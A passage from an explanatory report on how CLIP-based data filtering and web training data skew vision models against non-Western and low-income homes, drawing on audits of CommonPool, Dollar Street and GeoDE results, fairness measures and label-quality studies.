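The stricter the filter, the more the second group loses from the same gap in scores. This matters because builders tend to filter strictly. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and 0.3 is an arbitrary choice, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the loss in any actual dataset.

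### An audit of CommonPool

In 2024, Hong and colleagues applied the standard filter that keeps the top 30% to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter keeps.

CommonPool doesn't record where a picture comes from or who is in it, so the team inferred this in several ways:

- **Text:** Software detected the language of 100,000 captions. The team also searched captions for words that name a religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.
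- **Image:** Amazon's Rekognition software estimated age and gender in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. To assign race, the team used CLIP to match each face with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own.
- **Website:** The team used the country endings of web addresses and, for about 770,000 pairs, the country of the website's server.

English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% overall. These figures imply that about 20% of captions in other languages combined passed, and that filtering raised the English share to about 57%. A large gap is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English text. Among the other common languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had some of the highest pass rates.

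Languages that were rarer in CommonPool also tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes a rare group at a higher rate than a common one. They also found it for gender. Among pictures with one face, Rekognition classified 42.1% more as men than as women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

The pattern did not hold for race. White people made up 66.8% of the faces, yet pictures of Black and Latino people passed the filter more often than pictures of White people, and pictures of Asian people passed least often. The race labels are not very reliable, partly because they depend on CLIP itself, but the results suggest that a filter doesn't penalize every rare group.

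Pairs from Western web addresses and servers generally passed more often than others, and pairs from news sites in the United States and Britain passed much more often than those from news sites elsewhere. Server locations are as rough a guide to origin as web addresses, since a Kenyan company can rent a server in Virginia. The direction of the effect is still believable because the language, address and server results agree.

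The cause is less clear. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Photo agencies presumably write literal captions so that customers can find the pictures. If Western websites write literal captions more often, their pairs would pass more often even if the filter were unbiased. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate this explanation from bias in the filter.

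Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller. Some non-Western countries had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. The English-only result is more relevant to DataComp-1B, the finished dataset, because its builders kept only English captions. For such a dataset, the language filter may well change the mix of countries more than the CLIP score filter does.

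### Filters since 2024

Dataset builders still use CLIP scores. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) proposes a different way to select pairs but reports that it does not beat the CLIP score, which "remains a very strong baseline". Some newer filters use other models to rate pairs. In *Trust the Model* (2025), a small vision-language model rates each pair from 1 to 10. On 4,994 pairs from CC12M, pairs with higher ratings also had higher CLIP scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the ratings work. It could equally mean that the new model has some of CLIP's weaknesses. Testing this would require comparing its ratings for correctly captioned pictures from rich and poor homes.

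A model can also filter its own training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that this tends to select samples that confirm what the model has already learned, and its method mixes data to counter the problem. Without a remedy like this, a model trained on few images of clay hearths would give such images low scores, remove them, and train on even fewer in the next round.

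The newest audit concerns a different kind of filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses CLIP's vector for an image to predict how highly people would rate its looks, from 1 to 10. LAION used it to pick attractive pictures for training image generators. In 2025, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* used an aesthetic score to filter 39 million images, and no other step after the initial size check removed more.

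*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. These were mostly Western paintings and photographs, along with 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 13,054 pictures of Islamic art reached the cut-off, nor did any of the 6,191 from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers see in this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by Western taste.

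The museum results only partly support this. None of the 30,011 pictures of Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either, and that department had the lowest median score. The predictor gives higher scores to realistic, flat pictures of landscapes, cities and people than to photographs of objects, and the museum's departments differ greatly in how many objects they hold. Comparing only paintings from different regions would be a better test of cultural taste.

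The evidence about the raters is stronger. More than half of the predictor's training images had scores from an English-language photography contest site, and most of the rest were scored by 294 AI enthusiasts, who probably lived mainly in the United States and Europe. The effect on web pictures is mixed, however. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning Muslims were less likely than average to appear in the top-scoring set. Captions mentioning Asian or African communities were more likely to appear there than captions mentioning Europeans, perhaps because captions seldom identify people as European.

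### The case for filtering, and the benchmarks behind it

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence for filtering. The team trained CLIP models of the same size with the same amount of computing, changing only the dataset. Every model trained on 12.8 billion samples, so a model with a smaller dataset trained on each image-text pair several times. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and the average score on all 38 of the team's tests, both in percent.

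| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rule (English, CLIP score) | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The gains are larger when computing is scarce. With a smaller model and a tenth of the samples, the best filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 63.1%. At full scale, the model trained on the filtered data reached 79.2%, slightly above the 78.5% of an existing larger model trained on LAION data with nine times as much computing. Random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, so the benefit comes from which pairs the filter keeps. Developers with a fixed budget therefore have a strong reason to filter.

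Critics reply that the tests measure the wrong things. The best filter in the table sorts the pool into groups of similar images and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet pictures, so the resulting model does well on ImageNet, as expected. ImageNet's pictures are disproportionately American. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) class ImageNet and the caption collections COCO and Flickr30k as "Western-centric", and found that the advantage of CLIP filtering on such tests did not extend to tests of cultural diversity.

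Some of these benchmarks don't favor the West in any obvious way. The list that Wang and colleagues give also includes slides of bowel tissue and close-ups of surface textures, and DataComp's 38 tests include satellite images. But these images don't contain household objects, so a filter could remove most kerosene lamps without lowering the scores on those tests. Gadre and colleagues checked geographic diversity separately. Their models did better than models trained on ImageNet but worse than models trained further on diverse, hand-picked collections.

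The loss from filtering doesn't always come with a benefit. Researchers removed samples with low quality scores from *FineVision* (2025), an open collection for training vision-language models, but this generally did not improve the trained models. They note that other teams have reported gains with different methods, so the result applies to the scores they used.

Filters can also look for images of underrepresented regions. To build the SEA-VL dataset, *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025) used one to find pictures relevant to Southeast Asia among nearly 1.3 billion images from COYO and LAION. It kept 1.28 million, or about 0.1%. This isn't an estimate of the region's share, because the cut-off was strict and the search couldn't recover images that LAION's own filter had already removed.

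*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* suggests another remedy, which is to filter different groups at different levels. In the example with two groups, keeping the top 30% of each would leave the second group's share at 10%. Grouping by language is easy because software can detect it from the caption, but grouping by country or household income is harder because captions often leave them out.

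## Tests of object recognition by household income and country

Researchers need tests to find out whether models misread pictures taken in a country such as Burkina Faso, because counting captions can only show that a dataset has few pictures from there. Since 2019, tests on Dollar Street have consistently found lower accuracy on pictures from poorer homes. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking, because the answer depends on the test and on how researchers calculate the gap.

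### Six systems in 2019

DeVries and colleagues tested the February 2019 versions of cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, along with a model trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Each system gave five labels per picture, and a person judged whether any of them matched Dollar Street's label.

The team sorted the pictures by household income and divided them into bins of about 2,370 pictures each. Incomes run to almost $20,000 a month, but most of the pictures come from homes below $1,000, so if the bins had covered equal income ranges, the top ones would have been nearly empty.

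Accuracy rose with income in all six systems. It was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. The paper doesn't make clear whether this means 10 percentage points or 10% of the higher figure. Accuracy in this test ranged from roughly 60% to 90% by country, so the two readings differ by one to four percentage points.

In the paper, accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso (the introduction gives 15 to 20). The country figures are less reliable than the income curve because the sample had 264 homes in 54 countries, or about five per country.

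Four years later, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* reported a much larger gap for CLIP, whose top-5 accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes. Most of the other models in that study had similar drops, although they differed in architecture, training method and amount of data (up to a billion images).

The CLIP test used a different selection of pictures from the 2019 test, grouped homes into three broad income levels, and scored answers automatically against a fixed list of labels. The human judges in 2019 could accept an answer that was nearly right. The results therefore do not show that CLIP performed worse for poor homes than the 2019 systems did.

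### Progress on ImageNet and progress elsewhere

To track progress, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) ran 98 old and new models through the same test in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* The models ranged from classifiers trained only on ImageNet to CLIP and DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from images without captions. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on another test and fitted a straight line.

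| Test | Pictures | Net improvement (points) | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | household objects worldwide | 18.9 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new pictures chosen like ImageNet's | 37.7 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | 63.0 | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual poses and places | 51.8 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | art and other renditions | 73.4 | 1.50 |

A slope of 0.53 means that a model scoring 10 points higher on ImageNet tended to score 5.3 points higher on Dollar Street. The same model would typically score 14.6 points higher on ObjectNet. Progress on ImageNet carried over to Dollar Street, but far less than to the tests researchers normally use to check whether a classifier works on unfamiliar pictures.

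Part of this contrast probably comes from Dollar Street itself. A better model scores no higher on a picture whose label doesn't fit what it shows, so such pictures flatten the line. The net improvement on GeoDE, which has clearer photographs, was 33.5 points, not far below the figure for ImageNet-V2.

Richards and colleagues also calculated the accuracy gap between Europe, where the models did best, and Africa, where they did worst. On Dollar Street, the gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, a family of classifiers from 2015, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the figures were 5.0 and 6.5 points. The Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the weakest model tested to the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa.

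General methods for making classifiers more robust hardly helped. Each of the five tested on one ResNet changed the Dollar Street gap by less than two points, in some cases widening it.

On GeoDE, the gap did not grow with ImageNet accuracy, and a mid-sized DINOv2 model had the smallest gap, at 2.5 points. Gadre and colleagues also found smaller differences between groups on GeoDE than on Dollar Street, both for their own models and for ImageNet classifiers. They note that the known geographic biases of ImageNet classifiers did not show up in their GeoDE results. A developer who tested only on GeoDE might therefore conclude that the problem is minor, even though results on Dollar Street would suggest the opposite.

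The tripling should also be interpreted with care, because a model that recognizes few pictures overall can't have a large gap in percentage points. Suppose a weak model recognizes 10% of European pictures and 5% of African ones, and a strong model recognizes 34% and 17%. The gap grows from 5 to 17 points, but European accuracy is twice African accuracy in both cases. Scores in this study were low enough for this to matter, with one vision transformer, a common type of image model, getting only 23.5% of the Dollar Street pictures right.

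### Points, error ratios and odds

At high accuracy, the choice of measure can matter even more. Suppose an old model recognizes 60% of pictures from poor homes and 80% from rich homes, and a new model recognizes 85% and 95%. Write *p* for accuracy on poor homes and *r* for accuracy on rich homes. Three reasonable measures then give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
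| Gap in points | r − p | 20 | 10 |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − p) / (1 − r) | 40/20 = 2 | 15/5 = 3 |
| Odds ratio | [r / (1 − r)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 4/1.5 = 2.7 | 19/5.7 = 3.4 |

The new model is much more accurate on pictures from both rich and poor homes. Errors per hundred pictures fell from 20 to 5 for rich homes, a 75% reduction, and from 40 to 15 for poor homes, a 62.5% reduction. The gap between the two groups halved, but pictures from poor homes now produce three times as many errors as pictures from rich homes, up from twice as many. The odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups, also got worse.

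Real models show the same pattern. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced DINOv2's successor, reports Dollar Street accuracy by income group for the new model and two earlier ones. SEERv2, the oldest of the three, also learned from images without captions. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Gap in points | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
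|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the gap in points between the high-income and low-income groups shrank by a fifth, the ratio of their error rates rose, and the odds ratio stayed at 4.36. The change could therefore be reported as progress, decline or no change, depending on the measure. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, all three measures improved slightly, because the low-income group gained 2.2 points and the high-income group only 0.4.

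*DINOv3* describes the difference as a drop of 23%. This is a relative drop, calculated by dividing the 21.3-point difference by the high-income accuracy of 90.9%, but a reader could easily mistake it for a drop of 23 percentage points.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone in a poor household who wants to use the model mainly needs to know that it fails on about 30% of pictures, down from 40%. The ratio of error rates is more useful for checking whether improvements cut errors by the same proportion in rich and poor homes. Studies should report accuracy for each group so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

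The newest study with results by income has the same ambiguity. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that predicts how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar pictures. It compares a model's outputs for pairs of ordinary ImageNet pictures:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference for pairs from the same class) / (average squared difference for pairs from different classes)

The score is close to 1 if the model gives nearly the same output for two teapots and very different outputs for a teapot and a shoe. Across 27 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures was 0.94, slightly higher than ImageNet accuracy's correlation of 0.90.

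Higher-scoring models tended to have a larger gap in points between higher- and lower-income homes (a rank correlation of 0.75), because they gained more points on higher-income homes. The relative gap did not change significantly with score (−0.38). Mahbub and Biswas conclude that better architectures help all income groups without closing the gap between them. But with only 27 models, a correlation of −0.38 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance, so their data are also compatible with a modest decline in the relative gap.

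The sample also covers only homes with incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, while Dollar Street as a whole includes much poorer and much richer homes. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) groups homes by taking the logarithm of income, dividing it by 3 and rounding to the nearest whole number. With natural logarithms, this puts homes below about $90 in the lowest group and homes above about $1,808 in the highest. Almost the whole *STAMP* sample would fall in the middle group, so the study provides little evidence about the poorest homes, where DeVries and colleagues found the lowest accuracy.

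### More data and larger models

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether larger training sets narrow the gap, as they might by including more examples of rare objects. They used datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. Every model trained on 100 billion samples in total, so a model with the smallest dataset went through it about a hundred times. The table shows the resulting income gaps on Dollar Street, in points.

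| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The paper concludes that more data reduces disparities, but on Dollar Street this is clear only for the small model. The large model's income gap hardly changed when its dataset grew a hundredfold. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one, so the amount of data changed while the mix of countries and homes stayed about the same. The results suggest that adding data with the same mix does little to narrow the income gap, at least in larger models, but they don't show what a more balanced mix would do.

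Overall accuracy on Dollar Street rose only slightly as well, from 50.0% to 52.6% for the large model. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that accuracy would level off at about 56% for all three datasets, even with unlimited computing power. The limit could be this low because some things are missing from web data, or because the test uses labels that more training would not teach a model to give, such as "toothpaste" for charcoal.

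*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of contrastive models from Google, trained on pictures with captions in many languages. The largest scored 57.2% on Dollar Street, with an income gap of 28.3 points, and the smallest scored 50.5%, with a gap of 33.3 points. Bigger models in this family tended to have smaller gaps. Richards and colleagues had found no such benefit from size, and in the 100-billion-pair experiment the large model had the widest gap.

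However, the gap narrowed little or not at all compared with earlier SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution. For one medium-sized model, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, while the gap fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points. The new training data and methods mostly raised accuracy for rich and poor homes alike.

On GeoDE, the same models have little room left to improve. Their accuracy ranges from 90.6% for the smallest to 95.7% for the largest, so any gap in percentage points will look small. A narrowing gap can also exaggerate the gain in fairness when errors are falling overall. For the large model tested by Wang and colleagues, the gap between regions on GeoDE fell from 3.6 points with 1 billion pairs to 2.7 points with 100 billion, while the average error rate fell from 6.0% to 4.8%.

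These figures are enough to put limits on the ratio of error rates, because GeoDE has about the same number of pictures from each of its six regions. Call the error rate of the best region *b*. With 100 billion pairs, the worst region's error rate is *b* + 2.7, and the other four lie somewhere in between:

- If the other four regions all do as well as the best one, the average is *b* + 2.7/6. Setting this equal to 4.8 gives *b* = 4.35, and the worst region has 7.05/4.35 = 1.6 times as many errors.
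- If all four do as badly as the worst one, the average is *b* + 5 × 2.7/6. Then *b* = 2.55, and the worst region has 5.25/2.55 = 2.1 times as many errors.

The true ratio must be between 1.6 and 2.1. The same calculation for 1 billion pairs gives 1.7 to 2.2, so the ratio may have barely changed, although the gap in percentage points fell by a quarter. When the best models are right 95% of the time on a test, relative differences can still be large, but a gap of two or three points depends on a small number of pictures.

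### The models people use now

As of December 2026, no published research appears to break down the object recognition accuracy of the current GPT, Gemini, Claude or Qwen models by household income. The most recent results by income are for models that convert images to vectors, or for plain classifiers. The DINOv3 results date from August 2025. In December 2025, Nwatu and colleagues tested a SigLIP 2 model and still found lower accuracy for pictures from lower-income households. Mahbub and Biswas published results in September 2026, but the 27 classifiers they tested are older types.

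The results for image encoders give some indication of how well vision-language models recognize objects, because many of those models contain an image encoder. *SigLIP 2* calls this a popular use of image encoders and tests it by connecting its own to Gemma 2, a Google language model. If the encoder's output doesn't distinguish a clay water cooler from a flowerpot, the language model can use only the rest of the picture to tell them apart.

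But a language model may be able to identify the pot from the rest of the picture, such as the cup beside it and the kitchen around it. It can also answer "a clay pot for keeping water cool" instead of choosing from a list that offers only "refrigerator". The income gap of current assistants could therefore be much smaller than SigLIP 2's 28 points. Still, it would be rash to assume that the gap has gone, because it changed little when the models improved in other ways.

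These assistants would not be difficult to test, but grading their answers would be harder than for older models. The answers are free text, so someone has to decide whether "earthen jar" counts as correct. People could do this, as in 2019, preferably people from the countries in the pictures. An automatic judge would be cheaper but might not recognize the object any better than the model it is judging.

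The other problem is that the models may already have been trained on the test images. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* requires that no classifier in its test be trained on Dollar Street, because the test is meant to measure how classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. But the photographs are on a public website, and outsiders cannot check whether a company's training data include them. Wang and colleagues searched their training data for images that appear in common tests and removed them. A company could do the same with the Dollar Street photographs and publish its results by income, or researchers could commission new photographs and keep them private.

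### A few hundred homes

The 38,479 pictures in the research version of Dollar Street come from only 404 homes, about 95 per home, and pictures from one home tend to have the same walls, lighting and camera. If a kitchen is dark, a model may misidentify the stove, the pots and the spices for the same reason.

The results are less precise than the number of pictures suggests because each home contributes many pictures. For example, a low-income group might have 40 homes with 95 pictures each, and a model might recognize 70% of the pictures. If all 3,800 pictures were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way. If accuracy varies from home to home with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is about 3.1 points. *Fairness Indicators* raises this concern about its own version of the data, which covers 289 households, and calculates its averages differently because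 of it.

Results for single countries are even less reliable. The median country has 407 pictures, about as many as four average homes would supply, and Canada has 45, fewer than the average for one home. A surprising score for a single country may therefore reflect a particular family's house more than the country.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model is tested on the same homes, and a dark kitchen is likely to lower all their scores. We can be fairly confident that DINOv3 recognizes more objects in these poor homes than SEERv2 does, but much less confident that its accuracy is 21 points lower for poor households around the world, particularly since Gapminder did not choose the homes at random.

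Income and region are also hard to separate. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* notes that the two overlap in Dollar Street, which helps explain why comparisons by income and by region give such similar results. Part of the 17-point gap that Richards and colleagues found between Europe and Africa is presumably due to income. Comparing African and European homes with the same income would separate the two effects but leave very few homes in each group.

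The objects in the pictures may also differ. Rich homes have dishwashers and poor homes often don't, so if dishwashers are easy to recognize, the model will score higher on rich homes even if it does equally well on everything both groups own. Using income bins with equal numbers of pictures doesn't solve this. Nwatu and colleagues compared richer and poorer homes separately for each of 270 topics, which removes most of the problem.

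Even a perfectly measured gap would not show what role the training data plays. The 98 models that Richards and colleagues compared differ in architecture, size, training method and data. Wang and colleagues changed the number of pictures but did not deliberately change which homes they show. Neither study added pictures of poor homes while holding everything else fixed.

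## What the misrecognised images have in common

A model can be marked wrong on a picture from a poor home for three reasons. The object may be hard to see because the room is dark or something blocks the view. The object may have an unfamiliar form, as when a family cooks on an open fire instead of a stove. Or the test's label may fit the picture badly, so that a sensible answer counts as wrong. More training pictures from poor homes could help the model recognise unfamiliar forms, but they wouldn't correct a bad label in the test.

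*Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues at Meta, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to find out what the errors have in common. The title of an earlier version began with "Pinpointing" instead of "Exploring".

### How annotators described the pictures

Twelve annotators in Indonesia (ten, according to the appendix) compared the Dollar Street pictures with typical pictures of the same class. They could choose from sixteen factors, including color, texture, shape, pose, background, darker lighting and occlusion (something blocking the view of the object). They chose 3.2 factors per picture on average, most often pose, background and pattern.

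Most factors were marked about equally often for rich and poor homes. Texture was the exception, marked on 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

A classifier trained on ImageNet selected the typical pictures, so a mark for "darker" means darker than the pictures that such a model classifies easily.

The team then compared these marks with CLIP's top-5 errors. For each factor X, they calculated an error ratio:

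error ratio = [P(X | error) − P(X)] / P(X)

If 10% of all pictures are marked "darker" but 20% of misread pictures are, the ratio is (20 − 10) / 10 = +1. A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among misread pictures as among all pictures.

| Pictures | Factors most associated with CLIP's errors |
|---|---|
| All | texture +0.88, occlusion +0.76, small object +0.73 |
| Low income | texture +1.7, occlusion +1.2, darker +0.9 |
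| High income | small object +2.8 |
| Africa | texture +1.6, occlusion +0.9, darker +0.8 |
| Europe | small object +2.8, several objects +0.7 |

Texture, occlusion and shape were also among the factors most associated with errors in the other models the team compared. The income gap in accuracy was three times as large for the quarter of classes whose marks differed most between income groups as for the quarter whose marks differed least. Roofs and ceilings differed a lot between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly did.

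### How much texture explains

A ratio of +1.7 means the texture mark is 2.7 times as common among low-income errors as in the pictures used for comparison. Gustafson and colleagues don't make clear whether the comparison set includes all pictures or only low-income ones.

The published figures fit the first reading, in which the comparison is with all pictures, much better. Given the sizes of the income groups, about 4.8% of all pictures have the texture mark, and the overall ratio of +0.88 implies that about 9% of all errors do. Adding up the errors from the three income groups also gives about 9% on this reading, but 13% if the comparison is with each group's own pictures.

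On this reading, about 13% of low-income errors have the texture mark (2.7 × 4.8%), compared with 10.2% of all low-income pictures. CLIP would misclassify about 42% of low-income pictures with the mark and 33% of low-income pictures overall. Most of the high ratio would reflect how often poor homes contain unusual textures. The ratios for occlusion and darkness probably need less correction, because annotators chose most other factors about equally often in each group. On either reading, more than 70% of low-income errors have no texture mark.

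The team also tested a remedy by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with one trained to rely less on texture. The method repaints training pictures in the style of unrelated paintings, so that an object keeps its outline but loses its usual texture. Top-5 accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0% overall, and from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income pictures with the texture mark.

The second gain is probably based on very few pictures. The paper lists 3,842 low-income pictures, so about 390 would have the texture mark, and the test covered only about half of the classes. If that left about 200 pictures, a gain of 4.1 points is about eight pictures. The team gives no matching figure for high-income pictures, so the test doesn't show that the remedy narrowed the income gap.

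The reason for expecting it to work has also become less certain. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) builds on experiments with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to identify these pictures by texture, whereas people tended to use shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or color in turn and measured how much this hurt recognition. They found that these classifiers rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts of an object.

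In many pictures from low-income settings, an annotator's texture mark may therefore reflect an unfamiliar form rather than a model's weakness for textures. A straw mat, for example, differs from a mattress in texture, but it also has a different shape and is a different object.

### Are the photographs simply harder?

Occlusion and darkness, unlike texture, depend mostly on how and where someone took the picture. A one-room home with a small window gives the photographer little light and little space to keep other things out of the frame. One could object that the income gap mostly reflects such difficulties and has little to do with the skew in the training data.

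Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and accuracy (−0.035 to −0.003, depending on the model). This rules out low resolution as the cause of the errors, but not poor lighting.

GeoDE is a better check because its rules required a well-lit, unobstructed object, so poor lighting and clutter can't explain much of the difference between regions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognized 85.8% of the pictures from Europe but only 78.7% of those from Africa. For fences, accuracy was over 88% in Europe, 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region differed from the overall figure by more than chance would explain, and 21 still did after a strict correction for testing so many objects.

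They could still explain part of the gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street, which is much larger than the gap on GeoDE. But GeoDE's contributors probably have higher incomes than many Dollar Street families, so the larger gap could equally come from the objects in poorer homes.

Another check is to train one model on each region's photographs and test both models on both sets. If one region's photographs were inherently harder to recognise, both models should do worse on them. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) did this with Flickr photographs of 600 kinds of object, using location data to sort them into American and Asian sets. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

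| Trained on | Tested on American pictures | Tested on Asian pictures |
|---|---|---|
| American pictures | 56.35 | 36.98 |
| Asian pictures | 40.43 | 60.37 |

Each model scored about 20 points higher on pictures from its own region. Let *h* be the advantage of testing a model on its own region, and *d* the extra difficulty of the Asian pictures. If the two effects add, the American model's gap is h + d = 19.37 and the Asian model's gap is h − d = 19.94. This gives h = 19.7 and d = −0.3, so the Asian pictures were no harder than the American ones.

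Part of the home advantage arises because different objects are common in different regions. When Kalluri and colleagues balanced the number of pictures per class, the American model's gap fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points. They attribute the rest to differences in the objects' design and surroundings.

This is good evidence that training on one region's pictures can cause a large gap even when photographic difficulty is the same. However, people who post on Flickr are rarely poor, so dark rooms may still cause many of the errors on photos of Dollar Street's poorest homes.

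### Different objects for the same job

Toilet paper shows how much an object's form can vary with income. In 2023, Nwatu and colleagues ranked the Dollar Street pictures by CLIP score. The search for "toilet paper" found 86.5% of the correct pictures from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest, where the label also covers leaves and newspaper. The researchers say CLIP would be expected to do badly on such examples.

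They also averaged CLIP's vectors for each combination of topic, country and income level, and looked for the closest matches. Toilets in poor Nigerian homes came out similar to backyards in rich Chinese homes, and beds in poor Malawian homes to walls in rich French ones. For topics in poor homes, 47% of the closest matches were things with unrelated names, compared with 33% in rich homes. The team interprets this as a sign of greater variety in poor homes. But the vectors came from CLIP, so the difference may also mean that CLIP is worse at distinguishing things in poor homes.

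*Culture Affordance Atlas*, from the 2026 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, is the newest study of form and function. Joan Nwatu, Longju Bai and Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan and Oana Ignat of Santa Clara University asked what each object in Dollar Street is for. For example, they grouped a French bed, a Nepalese charpai (a woven bed) and a Malawian straw mat under "sleeping".

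To build the atlas, the team had GPT-4o write a sentence about the function of each Dollar Street topic. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, described each picture, and GPT-4 picked out the object in that description that served the function. The researchers rewrote 1,458 of these object names by hand. The atlas has 367 pairs of function and object, each backed by at least one published source, usually an ethnography.

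The team then tested CLIP with two kinds of prompt, one naming the topic ("stove") and one describing its function ("an object that provides heat for cooking food"). With the function prompts, CLIP recognised stoves in Bangladesh, Cameroon and Indonesia that it had missed with the word "stove". Across 270 topics, the function prompts narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for a SigLIP 2 model.

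Both tests used the same photographs and model, so the wording of the prompts must account for part of the gap. The function prompts narrowed the gap but found fewer correct pictures overall. A prompt for something that cleans dishes brought up cooking utensils, a hairbrush and a toothbrush. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better results for poor homes, because the gap can also narrow when results for rich homes get worse.

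Prompts that combined the topic and the function raised recall markedly for the lower-income groups and reduced it only slightly for the higher-income ones. This suggests that CLIP recognizes some of these objects but doesn't connect them with the English word.

### Labels that fit badly

Some Dollar Street labels would be hard for people as well as models to predict from the image. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues explain that a picture of a hand may have the label "toothbrush" if it comes from a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers.

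Gustafson and colleagues asked their Indonesian annotators whether they agreed with each label, and the annotators disputed 2,476 of them (18.1%). To check whether the annotators had misunderstood local objects, the team showed the disputed pictures to people in several countries. People from the region shown rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere 46.8%. Local knowledge made little difference, so many of these labels seem to be poor descriptions wherever the viewer is from. If about half of the disputed labels are wrong, roughly 9% of the pictures are mislabelled.

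These problems are concentrated in certain classes. In the second round, people rejected 88.4% of the labels for toilet paper, 83.5% for refrigerators and 79.3% for toothbrushes, but only 10.0% for medication. Four of the ten classes with the most rejections (toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks) are also among the ten with the largest income gaps in accuracy. Bad labels could explain much of the gap in those classes, although unusual objects would tend to cause both disagreements about labels and model errors.

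The *Atlas* figure for mismatched labels, 38.25%, is about twice the share that the Indonesian annotators disputed. The two studies used different selections of pictures and may have applied different standards. A person might accept "bed" for a straw mat, while a language model comparing the two names might not. Native participants in seven countries approved 90% of the descriptions of functions in *Atlas*, but they did not check the names of the objects, so the Indonesian annotators' figure is the safer estimate.

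English also has more than one good name for some objects. GeoDE has separate classes for "dustbin" and "waste container", and CLIP recognizes only 37.3% of the dustbins. Many of its errors may be dustbins that it labels "waste container". Accepting the correct label anywhere in the first five guesses, as Gustafson and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

### An open fire as a stove

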